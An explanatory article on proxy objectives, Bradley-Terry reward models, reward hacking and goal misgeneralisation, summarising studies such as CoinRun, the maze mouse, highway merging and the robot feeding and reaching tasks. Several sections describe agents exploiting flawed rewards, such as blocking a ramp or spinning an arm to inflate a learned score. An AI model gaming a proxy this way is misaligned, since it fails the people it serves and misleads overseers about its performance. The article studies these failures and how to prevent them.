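# Proxy objectives and reward models that hide failures until the distribution shifts

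## How two different behaviours can earn the same score

In machine learning, a proxy objective is the score developers use to train or rank a system, such as a reward, a loss, a benchmark result or a rating from a model of human judgement. It stands in for the true objective, which is what the developers want but usually cannot measure. Two behaviours can differ under the true objective and still receive the same proxy score, so anyone who watches only the score cannot tell them apart. The difference appears when circumstances change, or when optimisation leads the system into situations where nobody has checked the score.

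*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. Its user likes A best, then B, then C, but the reward the agent has learned ranks A first, then C, then B. The paper gives only these orderings. If we add numbers for illustration, A is worth 3 to the user, B 2 and C 1, while the learned reward is 3 for A, 2 for C and 1 for B. In training the agent goes to A, as it would under either set of numbers, so an observer sees nothing wrong. If A is out of reach at deployment, the agent goes to C, which is worth 1 to the user, although B is worth 2 and just as easy to reach. The learned reward had B and C in the wrong order from the start, but this had no effect while A was available.

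Gleave and colleagues use the example against the usual way of checking a learned reward, which they call the rollout method: train an agent on the reward, then watch what it does. This can pass a wrong reward, as it does with A, B and C. It can also fail a right one, if the training algorithm is too weak to optimise it. (Their alternative, the EPIC distance, compares two reward functions directly and needs no trained agent.)

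### Rewards, policies and reward models

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or outputs. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, the policy sets a probability for each action in each state. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along the agent's path, usually with later rewards discounted. The value J of a policy is its average return.

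There is a second way of writing the value which makes ties easier to understand. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times, again discounted, that a policy π takes action a in state s. Then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Two policies therefore get the same score under a proxy reward exactly when their visit counts F, weighted by that reward, add up to the same total. This can happen because the proxy gives no weight to the places where the policies differ, or because the policies act the same everywhere they go in training. Visit counts depend on the environment as well as the policy, so in the second case the scores can differ at deployment even if the policies and the reward don't change.

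Regret is the true value of the best possible policy minus the true value of the policy in question. The agent that walks to C when it could have walked to B has a regret of 1. Computing regret requires the true reward, which people rarely have outside experiments. Experimenters choose a known reward as the true objective, keep it out of training and use it only to check the results.

Nobody can write a good reward by hand for tasks that involve human taste or judgement. Instead, developers collect human comparisons or ratings and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible, works this way. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions, then collect preference data and fit the reward model, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores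 (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

The formula behind most reward models goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes learning a reward from such comparisons, followed by reinforcement learning, as the standard approach to aligning language models. An annotator reads a prompt q and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the annotator picks y₁ with probability

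$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(y_1,q) - r(y_2,q)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead raises this to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons in the data.

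The model predicts which of two answers people will prefer from the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt therefore changes no predicted choice, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. The model also assumes that a single number can capture every consideration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this assumption alongside transitive preferences and the absence of annotator effects, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

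The formula shows how a reward model could rank B and C in the wrong order. Suppose annotators compare A with B a hundred times and A with C a hundred times, choose A every time, and never compare B with C. The true values put A one point ahead of B and two ahead of C, while the mistaken reward puts A two points ahead of B and one ahead of C. Both have an average loss of 0.22, and both would have perfect accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kinds. Comparing B with C would distinguish them.

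### Where ties come from

Two different behaviours can earn the same score because the scoring formula ignores the difference between them. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points only for the attic and the bedroom gets the same score whether or not it also cleans the kitchen. More data can't separate the two behaviours, because the same formula scores every new example, so someone has to change the formula.

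A tie by correlation holds only because two features go together in the training data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a set of photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier that uses the background is then as accurate as one that uses the animal. They also cite a medical case. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to spot the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

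A test set held back from training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, cannot break this kind of tie if its examples come from the same source as the training data. Lee and colleagues formalise this by considering all the functions whose error on the training distribution is below a small threshold. They observe that more samples from that distribution cannot separate these functions, because the functions give nearly the same answers on them. A single picture of a cow in a desert can separate them, because it is a distinguishing situation, one in which the proxy and the true objective favour different behaviour.

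Averaging can produce a tie because rare failures barely change the mean. If the cheese is in the top-left corner of 999 mazes out of 1,000, a mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most a thousandth of the available average score. The scores are this close even though, in this case, the training data do include a maze that distinguishes this mouse from one that seeks the cheese, and the reward for that maze is correct.

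The mouse example comes from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proves that a small shortfall in training can hide a much larger one at deployment. In the version given here, the true return lies between 0 and 1, and training stops within ε of the optimum. A situation is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C there under the true goal. Such situations make up a fraction α of training and a larger fraction β of deployment. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy counts as good enough in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly at deployment, and falls short of the best true return there by more than β times C. For example, with α and ε at 0.001, β at 0.9 and C at 0.5, a policy within 0.001 of the optimum in training can fall short by more than 0.45 at deployment.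 The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on which solutions the learning algorithm tends towards, which the proof does not model.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training removes the danger if it minimises regret in the situations where regret is largest, instead of maximising average return. An adversary that searches for high regret will keep moving the cheese out of the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. The guarantee assumes that the situations that distinguish the two behaviours are available before deployment and that the reward is reliable in them. The method therefore helps when the problem comes from averaging or from correlations that a simulator can break, but not when the two behaviours earn the same score by construction.

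### Shifts in the world and shifts that the policy causes

A distribution shift is a change in the situations a system meets compared with those of its training or testing. Some shifts have causes outside the system, as when A becomes unreachable or the cow appears in the desert, and a tester can at least try to list the likely ones in advance. This is harder for a policy-induced shift, in which the system's own optimised behaviour produces the new situations.

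*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses two small grid worlds to show the difference. In one, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. The longer episodes gave the agent time to destroy every monster, which it often did, and it then kept gathering shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

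The other environment has no separate test phase. An agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer are left, and it learns continuously as it acts. While the agent was still unskilled, improving meant chopping more trees, whether the goal was to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Once it became competent, the two goals required different behaviour. In most copies of the environment, it cut down every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. In runs where the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back once they were all gone.

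*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes the policy-induced shift in its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy already earns. By this definition, average speed is a fair proxy for traffic flow, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars are driven the way humans drive. The definition does not limit how wrong the proxy may be in states and actions that the base policy seldom or never visits, and strong optimisation may well lead there.

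Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy reward stays correlated with the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest. The correlation was lower the second time but mostly still high. Hacking occurred anyway, though not with proxies that were very closely correlated with the true reward. This is compatible with the result from Laidlaw and colleagues, who correlate rewards over single states and actions, while Pan and colleagues correlate them over whole runs. A high correlation before optimisation is weak evidence about what happens after it.

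### Misspecification, misgeneralisation and hacking

Reward misspecification is a fault in the score, where the proxy differs from the true objective in a way that affects behaviour in some situation. The reward that ranks C above B is misspecified even while the agent still goes to A. Pan and colleagues sort such faults into types, using road traffic as an example. Misweighting means counting the right things in the wrong proportions, such as giving too small a penalty for the acceleration that causes emissions. Ontological misspecification means measuring the right concept by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of average commute time. Misspecification of scope means measuring the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and the jams move to the side streets.

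If a reward doesn't monitor a street, a jam there has no effect on the score. Average speed and commute time can also give two behaviours similar scores, because they are usually correlated, but Pan and colleagues found a case where that correlation failed. They trained policies of different sizes to control some of the cars joining a highway, with average speed as the reward. Small policies merged their cars, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the highway kept their speed and the average rose, while the people on the ramp were stuck. Misweighting a goal rarely produces identical scores, but it makes a large difference between behaviours look small. Of the nine faulty proxies in the study, five led to a drop in true reward, four of them suddenly, at some threshold of model size. The remaining four proxies caused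 no such drop, so a faulty reward does not always lead to a bad outcome.

A system can learn the wrong goal even from correct feedback in training, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained beside an expert bot that knew the order. Following the bot earned the same reward as visiting the spheres correctly. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that took the wrong order, the agent still followed it, avoiding obstacles skilfully but collecting repeated penalties. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a better-known example, a game agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and notes that one system can have both a faulty reward and goal misgeneralisation.

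The right fix depends on whether the agent misgeneralised or the reward was misspecified. If the misleading bot is added to training, the correct reward will penalise the agent for following it. If the reward is misspecified, adding the failure case to training doesn't help unless the intended and unintended behaviours score differently. The distinction is less clear for reward models. Even if annotators label every comparison correctly, the fitted function may depend on a feature that merely accompanied the better answers. This is a kind of misgeneralisation by the reward model, and it gives the policy later trained on its scores a misspecified reward.

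In reward hacking, a policy exploits errors in the proxy to gain proxy reward at the expense of the true objective. This often happens because an accurate reward function and a faulty one agree well enough on ordinary behaviour that no check on ordinary behaviour can separate them. Optimising the faulty one then favours whatever it overrates. To handle this ambiguity, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats every reward with a set degree of correlation to the proxy as a candidate for the true one, trains the policy against the worst-case candidate, and reports better worst-case rewards in five test environments.

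### When a tie is harmless

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Their first example is a household robot that can clean three rooms. Each policy is a list of rooms to clean, and its value is the sum of those rooms' values. They call a proxy hackable if there are two available policies where the proxy scores one higher and the true reward scores the other higher. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

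| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value of the same rooms | What the proxy ranks the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | nothing |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | nothing |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it counts. Here it can leave out the kitchen, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. It can also safely treat rooms of unequal value as equal, unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

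Even in the first row, "harmless" means only that a gain in proxy score cannot make the house worse. The proxy gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, and also 2 points for cleaning the whole house. A robot that maximises it may therefore never clean the kitchen, which leaves a regret of 1.

Whether a proxy is safe also depends on which policies are available. The robot in the table either cleans a room or does not, so it has eight possible policies. If it can also randomise, the proxy in the first row is no longer safe, because it can favour the worse of two robots. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while a robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

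Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies contain an open set, roughly one with room for small adjustments in every direction, then an unhackable proxy must either rate all the policies the same or rank them exactly as the true reward does. So in that case, a proxy that ties two policies of different true value, and is not constant, must also rank some other pair backwards. The result still holds when the choice is narrowed to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain open sets.

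For a finite list of policies, there is always a proxy that is unhackable and not constant, yet ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. (On a line, a reward can only rank the policies forwards, backwards or all equal, so any proxy that is not constant and ranks them differently from the true reward must reverse its ranking.) Laidlaw and colleagues object that unhackability is too strict to be useful, since it requires a proxy equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. This objection is fair for the full set of policies but not for finite sets.

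Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts every reversed pair, including pairs that no training run would encounter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change, even though doing so would earn a high true reward. A hackable proxy may therefore never lead to hacking. The three-state agent's learned reward is hackable from the start, because the agent can go to either B or C and the reward ranks them in the wrong order, but the agent's regret is zero as long as it can reach A.

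## A game agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall, then tested them on levels where it was at a random reachable spot. The agents still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

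The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by collecting the coin. But in training, an agent that ran to the right-hand end also collected every coin, so running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin. Running right was a proxy goal, correlated in training with the goal the designers intended.

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps of play. The agents learned from this variety to jump and dodge in layouts they had never met, but the coin was in the same place in every level. Procgen's creators tested agents on fresh levels from the same generator. An agent that always runs right would do well on that test, but a few levels with the coin moved would have exposed the fault.

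To find out how much variation an agent needs to learn to go for the coin rather than run right, the researchers trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that reached the end without the coin as goal misgeneralisation. Randomising the coin's position in only 2 per cent of training levels made agents much less likely to reach the end without it, and randomising it in more levels reduced these failures further.

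An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it less often than that. It is therefore probably a slight exaggeration to say that they ignored the coin.

### Actor and critic

"Run right" is only a guess about what the agents learned. An agent that had learned to run to the tall wall at the end of each level would have behaved the same way in training and in tests where only the coin moved. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers examined the two parts of the trained system.

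The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, which trains an actor and a critic side by side. The critic estimates from the screen how much reward remains. The actor chooses the moves, and training makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference.

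The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its estimate typically peaked just before the wall. If the actor had learned the same goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the actor had learned to run right, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. Correcting the critic might not fix the agent either, because an actor can diverge in this way even from a critic that has learned the true value of every situation.

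### Two mazes, and more keys than chests

In a maze game from the same suite, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. As with the coin, it could succeed in training by learning to reach either the object or the place. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still ran to the corner.

They also trained mice with the cheese at a random point within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The mice did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until it was quite large. The corner was no longer a perfect proxy in these mazes, but a mouse that headed for it would still end up near the cheese. Moving the cheese a short distance therefore does less to correct the mouse than moving it far, even if the cheese is moved in nearly every level.

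In a second maze experiment, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could recognise it by colour or shape but not by position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both.

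In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. This delay lowered its return because later rewards count for less. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

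Collecting keys and opening chests were never exactly equivalent, even in training. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because they appear more often than rewards, which makes them easier to learn from. More generally, they argue that goal misgeneralisation requires both training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not at test. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but the paper offers no way to predict which agents will learn the proxy.

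### Levels that distinguish two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a general theory from these case studies. In their theory, a level is one possible version of an environment, such as one maze with its walls and cheese. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise.

In their version of the mouse game, the proxy goal is the top left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, the maze is distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there. This holds even if the corner is walled off, because all policies then do equally well on the proxy goal, including some that never go near the cheese. If the cheese is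 walled off instead, the maze is non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn a reward.

Their theorem that a small shortfall in training can hide a large one at deployment rests on simple arithmetic. As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and at deployment, ε is the shortfall that training tolerates, and true returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in any distinguishing one. Write ℓ for its average loss in the distinguishing levels, which may differ between training and deployment. Its shortfall compared with the best policy is then

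$$\text{in training: } \alpha\,\ell_{\text{train}} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{at deployment: } \beta\,\ell_{\text{deploy}}.$$

If α is no larger than ε, training may therefore stop at this policy.

Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels and 95 per cent of deployment levels are distinguishing, and that the policy loses 0.8 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and pursuing the proxy goal could lose at most 0.01 there. At deployment its average loss is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A developer who accepts any policy within 0.01 of the optimum in training could therefore deploy one that loses most of the available reward.

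A policy within ε of the optimum can lose at most ε/α on average in the distinguishing levels of its training set, so the limit falls as α rises. When ε and α are both 0.01, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.1, which rules out the policy that loses 0.8 in each such level. Training for longer also helps if it lowers ε.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret as an alternative, which scores each policy on the mixture of levels that gives it the highest average regret. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of this, the policy's regret is at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. In the example, an adversary that picked only distinguishing levels would give the proxy-seeking policy a regret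 of 0.8, eighty times the tolerance. Conversely, only policies that nearly minimise the worst-case regret are within ε of the best return on every possible mixture.

The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't see everything about its level. When two levels look the same but need opposite moves, no policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Once the policy reaches the lowest possible regret on the hardest mixture of levels, training may stop improving it on easier mixtures.

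Maximising the worst-case return instead of minimising regret does not work, because an adversary that looks for low returns will choose mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing from these. When the researchers tried this in the mouse game, unsolvable mazes made up around 80 per cent of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is zero, so the regret is also zero.

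### Training on the levels with the highest regret

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13-by-13 grid. Cheese in the Corner follows the first maze. Keys and Chests has three keys and ten chests in its ordinary levels, and ten keys and three chests in its distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish. The researchers trained agents with between 0.001 and 10 per cent distinguishing levels, and with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, then tested them on distinguishing levels.

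They compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, with two methods of environment design, in which an adversary chooses levels with high regret. One method, prioritised level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, the alterations could move walls or the starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

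With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The failing agents did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones, so incompetence alone does not explain their failure.

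These thresholds depend on the design of the game. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers encoded the dish once, every method did fairly well even when distinguishing levels were rare. So the 2 per cent that was enough to make missed coins much rarer in CoinRun may not hold for other games.

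Extra training had a limited effect. When 0.1 per cent of the levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training still did not match most of the regret-based methods at 200 million.

The regret-based methods usually did better because the adversary trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mixture. In Cheese in the Corner, all these methods avoided the wrong goal when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the mixture, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

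Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return for each level, which the researchers computed with an algorithm that solves the game. That return is usually unknown outside such small games, so they also estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level minus its latest return. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. The estimated regret is then too low, and the adversary passes over the levels that would have corrected the agent.

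Prioritised level replay is also limited to levels it has already drawn, so it seldom finds distinguishing levels when they are very rare and cannot help when there are none. ACCEL had the same problem when its alterations could not create distinguishing levels. When they could, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mixture contained no such levels. In tests that kept the walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions, some trained agents handled most positions but failed at a few.

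Developers who use minimax regret don't have to know in advance what the proxy goal is or which levels are distinguishing, but their simulator has to be able to produce distinguishing levels. This is easy in a maze, where a program can put the cheese on any free square. It is much harder if the proxy goal and the intended goal differ only in situations that nobody has thought to simulate, or that the simulator renders badly. If none of the levels available in training are distinguishing, an agent with the wrong goal can have zero worst-case regret over them.

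The reward must also be right in the distinguishing levels. Regret is a difference between two returns, so an adversary that calculates it from a faulty reward will look for levels where the agent misses out on that faulty reward. In the mouse game, if the reward were for reaching the corner, the corner-seeking mouse would have no regret wherever the cheese was. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such rare cases, and a reward learned from data may never have been corrected there.

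### What counts as low reward

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks more like that of a goal-directed agent than that of an unoptimised device. To make this comparison, they compute two probabilities for the path τ that the policy takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

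In the formula on the left, R ranges over possible goals, η(R) is the prior weight of each goal, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path τ. On the right, d ranges over mechanical rules for choosing moves. The policy counts as goal-directed if the left-hand probability is larger on average.

The researchers checked this on paths they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid world. A path to the goal's old position and a path to its real position each had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation can separate a wrong goal from lost competence on a board where someone can list every goal. In large environments it quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to choose sensible prior weights.

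Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that this definition makes goal-directedness precise but doesn't specify what counts as low reward. They find the same gap in the work of Shah and colleagues, who show a random policy's score for comparison in two examples but specify no reference value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure regret, which is exact but compares a policy only with the best possible one. A policy can have high regret and still leave people better off than they would be without it.

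Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest two other points of comparison. The baseline value V∅ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and any performance below it is harmful. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get from a course of events that had nothing to do with their preferences, such as a city whose every block had been set at random. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

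$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase scores only slightly below the baseline.

The coin, cheese and chest experiments could not have shown harm by this standard, because their rewards are never negative. An agent that misses the coin earns zero, the same as the designers would get with no agent. The agent that gathers too many keys still opens some chests, so it is useful despite its regret. In Shah and colleagues' study, however, the agent that followed a misleading bot collected repeated penalties, and an agent like that can end up with less reward than if it had stood still.

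## Robot rewards that learned direction in place of distance

When a robot learns its reward from human comparisons, the learned reward can itself be wrong, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on held-out test data but a policy optimised against it does badly under the true reward.

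The study mainly used three simulated tasks. In the reaching task, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In the scratching task, the arm must move a tool across an itchy spot on a person's arm without pressing too hard. Each task's designers had written a reward function for it, which the study used as the true objective.

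The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing some, all or none of its actions with random ones. They then used the true reward, rather than human judges, to decide which of two recordings was better. For the largest dataset, they compared every pair among 324 recordings, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a small neural network to these with the Bradley-Terry model and tested it on 1,770 comparisons among 60 other recordings. Finally, they trained one policy on the network's scores and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

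| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on it | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Overfitting doesn't explain these results, because the networks were about as accurate on the test comparisons as on the training ones. More data helped only in feeding, where success rose from 5.7 to 43.7 to 60.3 per cent as the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. Success never exceeded 10 per cent in reaching or 1.3 per cent in scratching. The data were also less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, since the 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 recordings, all made in the same way.

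### Bad policies with high scores

When a policy fails, either the reward is wrong or reinforcement learning has failed to optimise it. To find out which, Tien and colleagues compared a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the first policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the second scored 3.4. Under the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6 respectively. The two rewards also ranked the policies in opposite orders in the feeding and scratching tasks.

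In the reaching task, the problem was the learned reward, because reinforcement learning found behaviour that this reward wrongly scored very highly. In another task, where a simulated two-legged animal called HalfCheetah has to run fast, the problem was reinforcement learning. With the largest dataset, the learned reward gave 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and only 191 to the policy trained on the learned one. It ranked the two policies correctly, but training on it failed to find the better behaviour.

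### In front of the face and behind the head

In the feeding task, the true reward penalises the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The network's inputs included the spoon's position relative to the mouth as three signed numbers, one for each axis. On the front-to-back axis of the head, the network learned that further back is better, when it should have learned that any offset from zero is bad.

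To see why the comparisons didn't prevent this, take that axis alone and ignore the rest of the reward. Put the mouth at 0 and let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind. The two candidate rewards are

$$r_{\text{distance}}(x) = -|x|, \qquad r_{\text{signed}}(x) = x.$$

With the spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth, both formulas give −20. At 5 cm they give −5, and at the mouth they give 0. As long as the spoon stays in front, the formulas give identical scores and therefore predict the same choice in every comparison. At 20 cm past the mouth, behind the head, the first formula gives −20 and the second gives +20. A policy that optimises the second will therefore carry the spoon past the mouth and keep going.

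Direction and distance explain the preferences equally well here because they are correlated, and comparing a spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth with one 20 cm behind it would distinguish them. The real data contained some positions on the far side of the mouth, but in most recordings the spoon approached from the front, and low-reward states were much rarer behind the head than in front. A few such comparisons would barely have affected the average test accuracy.

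The trained robot still succeeded in 60.3 per cent of its attempts, but its average true reward was −27.4, compared with 128.9 for the policy trained on the true reward.

### The spinning arm

In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm that reached the target, so one would expect it to give a folded, spinning arm a low score.

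The extra score came from speed. The network's inputs included the angular velocity of both joints, which doesn't affect the true reward. In the training data, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and the network learned to add a little to the score for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of speed adds 0.01 points per time step. A speed of 5 then adds 0.05 points, too little to change many of the comparisons in the data. A speed of 200 adds 2 points, which can outweigh everything the arm loses by missing the target.

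The other terms did little to discourage spinning. The true reward penalises effort at both joints, but the learned reward penalised it at only one and mostly rewarded it at the other. It also gave a higher score as the fingertip's signed offset from the target increased along one axis, much as in the feeding task.

The scratching robot showed both kinds of error. It turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch because the network had put too much weight on the movements of two joints. The network had also learned a signed offset instead of a distance.

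The spinning problem could not show up in the test recordings because none of them included an arm spinning that fast. The policy reached those speeds only because it was optimising the learned reward, so this is a policy-induced distribution shift.

### What made the learned rewards worse

Tien and colleagues next varied the inputs, the networks and the labels. Performance in the reaching task improved almost linearly as they removed distractors, which are inputs, such as joint speeds and angles, that have no effect on the true reward. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the network was wrongly combining information that does affect the true reward, namely the spoon's offset from the mouth.

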